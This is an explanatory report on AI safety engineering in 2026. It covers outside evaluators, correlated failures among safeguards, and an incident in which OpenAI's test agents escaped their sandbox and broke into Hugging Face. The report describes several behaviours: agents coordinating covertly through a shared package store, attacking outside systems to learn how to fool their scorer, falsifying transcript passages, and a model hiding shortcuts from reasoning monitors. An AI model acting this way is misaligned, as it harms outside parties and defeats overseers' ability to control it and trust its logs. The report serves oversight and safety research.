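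METR wrote its October review of the misalignment section under the older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement that same month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

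METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, finding it plausible that they already had.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same day, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, even though METR says much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations.

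This falls short of what Cotra (2026) asks of evaluators in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims are still too vague to verify cleanly. She says evaluators should investigate for themselves and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too.

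Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the arrangement altogether. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence by whether evaluators hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, which doesn't cover friendships.

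The social ties are a fair concern, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports several times. Gyges's other objections, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has, are harder to answer. Six people can examine only a small part of a company that had to search 481 million transcripts to answer one question. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices.

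### Other assessors and the first legal requirement

OpenAI had already used outside testers before releasing models, as *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements for closer assessment with four organisations, including METR. The six companies named in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord signed in September. An Illinois law will require annual audits of several companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

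| Arrangement | Who assesses | Timing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Six METR employees | Announced in October 2026 | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Announced in November 2026 | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Outside auditors for six companies | Companies are to hire them by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
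| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors of large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | Required by law |

OpenAI's four assessors have a wider range of skills than METR has alone, but each works within an agreed scope. A danger that falls between two scopes could go unnoticed, as problems between the parts of the Atlas missile did. OpenAI can redact confidential information. It can also ask for a delay in publication, which is a serious drawback if an assessor finds a problem shortly before a release.

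METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Assessing the companies together makes it easier to notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have. However, any danger that METR's methods miss could go undetected at all of them.

The Illinois law makes audits mandatory, so a company can't withdraw as it could from a voluntary arrangement, but the law doesn't guarantee that the audits will be demanding. If auditors judge a company only against its own framework, it could pass by carefully following a weak policy. Minimum standards for internal controls are due under the White House accord by 31 January 2027. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

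## Defense in depth: whether the layers fail independently

In its risk reports, Anthropic relies on several safeguards together because it doesn't think any one of them is strong enough alone. How much the combination helps depends on how often the safeguards fail together. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades under the name *defense in depth*. They try to keep the layers independent, so that whatever defeats one leaves the next intact. AI companies have adopted the phrase, but it is harder to tell whether their layers are independent.

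### Five levels in a nuclear plant

A water-cooled reactor typically has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the walls of the cooling system and the containment structure. The barriers also need protection, so engineers added levels of defence around them. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels. The last column of the table below applies them to a cooling pipe.

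| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Builders give the pipe a wide safety margin |
| 2 | Detect faults and correct them | Instruments reveal a small leak |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | The pipe breaks, and emergency cooling starts automatically |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Emergency cooling fails, and operators pump in any fresh water they can find |
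| 5 | Limit the harm outside the plant | Radioactive material escapes, and the authorities shelter or evacuate people nearby |

Prevention comes first because a plant behaves more predictably in normal operation than after something has gone wrong. But the IAEA's advisers thought it would be inconsistent to drop the emergency plans at level 5 just because the first four levels should make them unnecessary.

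A failure at one level shouldn't weaken the levels after it. Fire threatens this principle because it can both start an accident and destroy the equipment for controlling it. Designers therefore put duplicate safety systems in separate fire zones. Separation doesn't help if both systems have the same design fault, so designers also use *diversity*, or equipment that does the same job in a different way. One pump might run on electricity and another on steam.

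Operators can't justify running a reactor with one of its defences missing on the grounds that the others are in place. Uber did something similar before the Tempe crash, when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second person from the car. Independent levels of defence aren't feasible for a few events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, so engineers compensate with carefully chosen materials, extra margins and regular inspections.

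Independence also makes safety easier to demonstrate. Suppose a plant can tolerate one uncontrolled accident per million faults. With three independent levels, each can fail once in 100 faults, and by the rule of three, about 300 tests of each level without a failure would support that rate. A single level would need about three million. The IAEA likewise argues, without these figures, that moderate failure rates can be observed but extreme ones cannot. It adds that common causes, software reliability and safety culture are difficult to express as probabilities, so designers should limit their influence instead of relying on an estimate.

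The scheme is still in use. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors. The agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) updates a method for checking all five levels, in which assessors consider what could challenge each safety function and how those challenges could arise.

### How OpenAI and Google use the phrase

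OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth across the model lifecycle", which has three stages. During research, OpenAI contains the model in an isolated computing environment. When employees start using it, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, the company adds protection against misuse. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

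Unlike the five levels of a reactor's defence, these stages are not all in place at the same time. Once customers are using a model, the research environment no longer contains it. The reviews give OpenAI more than one chance to notice a problem, but a model that has learned to recognise a certain test will probably pass it at every review.

The safeguards within a single stage match the levels more closely. In research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, which resembles level 1. It monitors everything its most capable research models do (level 2), and if one reaches the internet, the system alerts staff and pauses the work (level 3). OpenAI can also halt a job centrally, which is roughly level 4. Level 5 would be a plan for people outside the company, such as instructions for hospitals after a cyberattack, and no AI company could carry that out alone.

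The monitoring has layers of its own. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five, starting with activation probes (simple detectors that read the numbers inside a model as it works), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* uses "defense-in-depth" more loosely, to mean a combination of access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing traffic, and monitoring.

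Google's safeguards for its Gemini 4 Argon model are similar. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards that act while the model answers, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a trusted access programme. It also covers "AI control", which means restricting and watching a model in case it works against its developers.

Both companies use quite different kinds of measures, which is promising. But nobody can tell from a list of measures how often two of them would miss the same case, and none of the nine elements METR found in company policies is a test for such shared failures.

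### The beta factor

Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and a monitor that checks the same requests also misses 1%. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. If they always miss the same requests, the monitor adds no protection, and one in 100 gets past both.

Engineers commonly estimate where a system lies between these extremes with the *beta-factor model*, which came out of reactor safety work in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other layers. For two layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

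P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause defeats both layers, and the second is the probability that they fail separately on the same request. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%, so both layers miss about one request in 900.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
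| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third layer that the same shared causes also defeat would improve the failure rate only from one in 900 to about one in 1,000, compared with one in a million for three independent layers. Adding more such layers would not improve the rate beyond one in 1,000. Keeping two layers but halving β to 5% would bring it to about one in 1,700.

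β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety functions, includes a scoring method based on factors such as how well engineers have separated the channels and how much the channels differ. That method suits hardware and would mean little for two language models. An AI company could measure the overlap directly by running both layers on the same 100,000 dangerous requests. Suppose each layer misses 1,000. If the layers failed independently, about 10 requests would get past both. A count of around 108 would imply a β of 10%. The test is easy to run, but it reveals only the shared causes that happen to occur in the test requests.

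### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

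Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult; they hadn't copied from one another. One mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer at a computer's limited precision.

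Layers can therefore fail together without sharing any component. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and two reviewers catch every easy case but each independently miss half of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 1% of cases overall. A quarter of the hard cases, or one case in 200 overall, get past both reviewers, which is fifty times the rate found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Voting still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about 37 times in a million, a 19-fold improvement on the average single version, which failed about 700 times in a million. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have been far too optimistic. Results from students working on one program can't represent all software, and the correlation could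 plausibly be higher or lower elsewhere.

### Correlated errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined a similar question about AI. It covered more than 350 language models, using their answers on two public leaderboards and in a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

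Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A company that buys its reviewer model from a competitor therefore gets less diversity than it might expect.

The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it differs from a beta factor, which also depends on how often both are wrong about the same question. Some of the agreement may also be harmless. Large question sets usually contain some incorrect official answers, and two good models that answer those questions correctly would both be marked wrong. This could explain some of the correlation among the most accurate models, though probably not most of the agreement across hundreds of weaker ones.

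When a company has one model check another, the danger is that both make the same mistake, because their agreement makes everyone more confident in the wrong answer. If they make different mistakes, their disagreement can prompt a person to check the answer.

Companies can also test the reviewing model on the wrong kind of error. If engineers plant 100 bugs in a program and the reviewer finds 95, it may still find a smaller share of the bugs another model leaves in its own code. The model that wrote the code failed to notice those bugs, and a similar model may well overlook them too. A fair test would use mistakes that models have really made. Conventional tools such as test suites help because they run the code and don't depend on a model's reading of it, unless a model wrote the tests.

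All of this concerns honest mistakes. If the reviewer is a copy of the model it reviews, and the model has a hidden aim, the copy might let bad work through on purpose. Accuracy tests wouldn't reveal that kind of correlated failure.

### Google's training penalty

A developer can also create a shared weakness by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Many developers read a model's reasoning to catch shortcuts, because they are often spelled out there.

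Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report.

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting suspicious words would have suggested that the problem had more than halved when it was growing. If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

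Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The evidence that the penalty also increased the use of shortcuts is weaker, since shortcuts might have increased anyway. The run Google analysed was also small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

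In nuclear terms, a fault at level 1, where training should prevent bad behaviour, damaged the instruments at level 2. Such a fault would affect every layer that relies on the written reasoning, whether a filter, a reviewing model or a person reads it. A single training mistake could weaken three such monitors at once, even though a company might count them as three separate layers. Checks on the finished work would be affected much less, and in this case Google could tell from them that the shortcuts hadn't gone away.

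The remedy resembles the nuclear rule of separation. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that follows this rule gives up one way to correct the model to keep a more trustworthy way to observe it. That seems worthwhile, although training on final answers alone could still influence the reasoning indirectly.

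### Attackers who look for the gaps

The calculations so far treat failures as chance events. Kroll and colleagues reject the Swiss cheese model because it makes this assumption. They also criticise multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts, especially when the figures come from a part's manufacturer and assume proper maintenance. They write that the result is "a false sense of control". This warning applies to AI companies because they usually make their own safeguards.

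The assumption that layers fail independently is even less safe with attackers, who can keep trying and learn from each refusal. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past both layers, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through. If one in 900 does, the chance is about 67%. Someone who learns between attempts will have a higher chance in either case.

Nuclear security has the same difficulty. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the fences, doors and alarms around nuclear material are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and all depend on a response. If the guards don't come, a stronger door only delays the theft. Likewise, an AI company's monitors, however many there are, protect nobody unless a person or a system acts on the alerts in time.

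The best reply to the objection is to use different kinds of layers. An attacker who tricks a model into answering a question still doesn't have a vetted account, and neither the trick nor an account gives access to a computer that isn't connected to the internet. Suppose a company adds an access check to the filter and monitor from the earlier example, which together miss about one request in 900. If the check wrongly admits 1% of attackers and shares none of the other layers' causes of failure, the combined miss rate falls to about one in 90,000. A third layer that shared those causes would have lowered it only to one in 1,000.

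This reply is strong for attacks that go through the company's own service. It is much weaker if someone steals the model's weights, because filters, monitors and account bans all run on the company's computers and wouldn't restrict a stolen copy. Theft of the weights is like the rupture of a reactor vessel in that the later layers can't be counted on, so the company has to put its extra margin into preventing it.

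Even very different layers usually have the same managers. The IAEA treats quality assurance and safety culture as prerequisites for all five levels, so a failure in either can weaken every level. A company in a hurry to release a model might shorten its tests, loosen its access rules and leave alerts unread in the same month. No choice of technology removes that common cause, and a β measured on 100,000 test requests wouldn't include it.

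## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and safety cases for training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests and wasn't running others, so safety depended almost entirely on the isolation. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document why a training run is safe before continuing it, much earlier than they usually write a safety case.

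### The tests and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and bring back a hidden code, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it left out the filters that stop customers from using the models for hacking. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. Agents could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran, and the store had internet access to fetch new packages.

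METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models. Agents running on an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone, but some noticed traces of others in the package store and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

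Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

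OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes the agents' worry about the scorer. Both accounts could be true, for different agents or on different days. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others refused.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered its own role only after a security alert on 19 July. It acknowledges in its technical report that a separate attack on its own systems set off that alert.

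METR's findings have limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from a nearly complete copy of the main board, but the account of motives is less certain because it depends on interpreting the reasoning in about 1,300 very long transcripts.

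### The attack as a chain of events

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents left notes for one another in the package store and later reached the internet | A team noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test took control of the store | On-call staff traced an alert to the test but advised that it needn't stop |
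| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the store | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the store, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by another route and started a new message board | Staff didn't notice |
| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed login credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Staff didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems | Staff responded to an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

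An analyst who sees the attack as a chain of events can suggest a sensible way to break it at almost every link. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, given each agent a separate package store, or kept the store off the internet. Hugging Face's users could have kept their credentials private. OpenAI described the attack in similar terms, as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

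But OpenAI had already broken the chain once. On 5 and 6 July its staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, and rebuilding the store happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Thicker metal protects a corroding tank because corrosion doesn't look for another way out, whereas these agents did.

### The attack as a failure of control

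CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. It uses the same STAMP model as STPA, which analysts apply before a loss occurs. In CAST, analysts identify the hazard and the safety constraints that should have prevented it. Then they ask what each person or system in the control structure was responsible for, what they did, and why it seemed reasonable at the time. Asking why it seemed reasonable guards against hindsight, which can make sensible decisions look foolish once the outcome is known.

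In this case the loss was the compromise of other people's systems and private data. The hazard was that agents under test could act on systems outside the test. At least four constraints failed.

| Safety constraint | Who or what had to enforce it | How control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test must not reach outside systems | Sandboxes, network controls and the package store | The store had internet access and undiscovered weaknesses |
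| Agents on separate tasks must not communicate | Sandboxes | The agents shared a store that didn't keep its users apart |
| Staff must stop a test when agents leave its limits | On-call responders and their managers | They let the June test continue and resumed testing after two days in July |
| Safeguards must match a model's abilities, even during tests | OpenAI's leaders | The tests ran without customer safeguards or monitoring of the agents' reasoning |

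The package store appears in two rows because it connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) warns that if analysts draw the system boundary too small, some risks never get addressed. An analyst who drew that boundary around a single sandbox would have missed the store's role.

#### Missing feedback

The leaders who handled the July intrusion didn't know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered, although another team had noticed it in May. An analyst using CAST would ask how a research team was supposed to report such an observation to the security staff, and whether anyone had told the team to do so.

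OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had studied the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the same incident is an easy test for them.

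According to a New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed executives months before the incident to warn that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If this is right, better sensors alone wouldn't have been enough, because the executives had received a warning and put the release schedule first.

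The agents also tried to corrupt the feedback. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages, which showed a different command from the one the agent ran. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but an investigator would need to find out whether they are before relying on the logs.

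#### What OpenAI wrongly believed

The responders in July apparently thought they were dealing with insecure software. They repaired it, reported the weakness to its maker and resumed testing. That is a normal response to a software fault, but it makes much less sense as a response to an intruder, because it lets the intruder back in after the repair. OpenAI now says it had not yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment.

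A more basic belief was that isolation was strong enough to make up for the missing safeguards. This belief wasn't careless, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox. But the nuclear rule against running a reactor with one defence missing exists because the remaining defences can have undiscovered faults.

OpenAI's policies encouraged the same belief. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against severe harm during development only once a model reached the "Critical" threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's released models, and internal use only in some cases. A company finds out whether a model is dangerous by testing it, so if strong safeguards depend on the result, the riskiest test may take place without them. A better decision on 27 June might have prevented this attack, but it wouldn't have removed this gap in the policies.

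#### What the public evidence can't settle

Outsiders don't know why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue, what instructions they had, or whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone. A CAST investigator would interview both groups. METR couldn't answer these questions because OpenAI's response, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

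The role of training is also uncertain. OpenAI found that probing of infrastructure and serious unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded agents for such behaviour in some cases. This suggests that training taught the agents to look for ways around obstacles, but doesn't show how they would have behaved without those rewards.

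The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to share, though that was a great deal, whereas the NTSB had legal powers to demand evidence from Uber after the Tempe crash.

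### Two pauses

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and started rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

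OpenAI devoted significantly more computing power to monitoring. Monitors must now read the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

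On 20 September, OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The incident was at least the third escape it had disclosed since July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it had described another model that left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

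The September event is a poor result for prevention, since a model reached the internet again after two months of repairs. How poor depends on whether the model used a weakness that OpenAI already knew about, which would point to slow repairs, or a new one, which would suggest that OpenAI's engineers can't find every weakness before its models exploit it. OpenAI's reaction had clearly improved, though, since it waited eleven days before resuming testing, compared with two days after finding the intrusion in July.

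In August the company still planned to let some research jobs fetch live web pages, case by case. By November it was running frontier training without live internet access. Removing a connection is closer to what Varshney calls inherently safe design than adding another filter to it, although the company still needs some way to keep it closed.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The difficulty in July was getting someone to give the order. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. The 30-minute rule would have saved about five of those hours, far more than a faster switch could. The switch would have made no difference in June, when staff had an alert and decided not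 to stop the test.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September, during the second pause. They recommend "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The Hugging Face attack is a good example, because a safety case for release would not have covered a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

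This moves OpenAI towards starting safety cases earlier, as Feakins and colleagues urge. Several of the rules also have counterparts in older industries.

| OpenAI's guideline | Closest engineering practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague writes a dissent report looking for flaws, and the training team must answer it | Recording defeaters in Assurance 2.0 | Assurance 2.0 has the case's own authors record the doubts |
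| Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run | Acceptance of high risks by senior officials under MIL-STD-882 | Any one reviewer can stop the run |
| Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Automatic shutdown of a reactor | A reactor shuts down when a measurement passes a limit, whether or not the operators respond |
| The company investigates the root causes of serious incidents and publishes the results | Accident investigation by the NTSB | The company investigates itself |

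The dissent report is probably the most useful of these. It would have given the employees who warned about monitoring a formal way to object, and required the training team to reply to them. It also partly addresses Leveson's objection about confirmation bias.

Individual vetoes help if the reviewers notice different things. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw. If they judge independently, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority will spot it only half the time. But the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all read the same document. If it didn't mention that the agents shared a package store, all three could easily miss the danger.

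Automatic pauses deal with alerts that nobody answers, but in June somebody answered wrongly. A better rule in the guidelines for such a case is that the company should be ready to pause every affected run as soon as a new discovery, such as a security weakness, undermines the safety case. That rule still depends on somebody recognising that the discovery matters.

OpenAI recommends looking for root causes through controlled experiments on training, such as removing a suspected influence to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. This could answer the open question about the research model. However, safety engineers are wary of the term "root cause" because an investigation can stop at the first convenient one. An experiment might show which rewards led the agents to cheat, but it couldn't explain why managers put the release date ahead of monitoring. OpenAI also plans to publish the operational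 changes that follow an investigation, and these could address such wider questions.

The guidelines make the leaders of a training run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it may also discourage them from calling something an incident. Dobbe's last lesson from Leveson, that blame is the enemy of safety, applies here.

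Recent departures suggest that candour may be hard to secure. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture, saying its sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, though their letter gives only their side. Requiring someone to write a dissent achieves little if that person expects to suffer for it. OpenAI's new embedded assessors may find it easier to object than its employees do.

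The guidelines also leave out evaluations. They call for documentation before a training run continues, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A careful safety case for training might still have exposed the problem, because agents had already misused the package store during training. OpenAI would do better to require a safety case for any test in which it turns safeguards off as well.

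OpenAI doesn't claim to have full safety cases yet. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and says that new and complex behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further, arguing that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that companies under pressure to keep going will do so dangerously, with a "stamp of approval". Westover's other main objection, that blocking dangerous releases comes too late, is weaker against OpenAI's guidelines because they apply during training.

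The worry about approval is harder to answer. On 6 July, OpenAI could have written a fairly persuasive case for resuming its tests. It had a tested sandbox, a rebuilt package store, and a fix for every weakness it knew about. A critic would have needed to know about the message board to see what was wrong with the case, and the people who knew about it were on another team.

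## Why the borrowing came late and what it cost

OpenAI analysed the hazards of Codex in 2021 but did not propose documenting the safety of training runs until September 2026, after its agents had broken into another company. Critics offer three possible explanations for such delays: the meaning of "safety" may have gradually changed, AI companies may have gained from changing it, or AI researchers may have had different professional training and too little time. The difference in training explains the early years fairly well. It explains the delay after 2021 much less well, because at least one leading company had already used safety engineers' methods by then. Commercial pressure is the likelier cause of that later delay.

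### How the meaning of "safety" widened

*Concept creep* is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way words about harm come to cover more and more. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. The word then spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also spread to milder acts, such as unintended or isolated ones, which he calls vertical creep.

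In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the same has happened to "safety". They start from a common engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, to property or to the environment. In AI, the word has spread horizontally to injustice, such as bias in hiring software, and to existential risk. It has spread vertically to emotional wellbeing. They think the technology itself drove much of this spread, because a chatbot can harm people in ways a pump can't.

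Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether the change is progress. A wider meaning of "safety" could lead developers to state exactly which harms a safety case covers, but it has also caused quarrels about what the field is for. After the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

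Fearnley and Habli use chosen quotations and don't measure how usage changed over time, so their evidence shows that the broad meanings exist but not how common they became. Leveson lets stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, so an engineer using STPA could already include unfair hiring without redefining anything. The frontier safety frameworks cover only very severe harms, which is the opposite of vertical creep.

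Concept creep is also a poor explanation for why the methods were missing, because a team can run a hazard and operability study just as well on a long list of harms as on a short one.

### Whether the companies gained from it

Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger claim. They argue that developers practise "safety revisionism" by keeping terms that defence officials recognise but changing their meaning, and so appear to comply with standards they don't meet. Their example is "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that companies do this instead of using fault trees and the other established methods.

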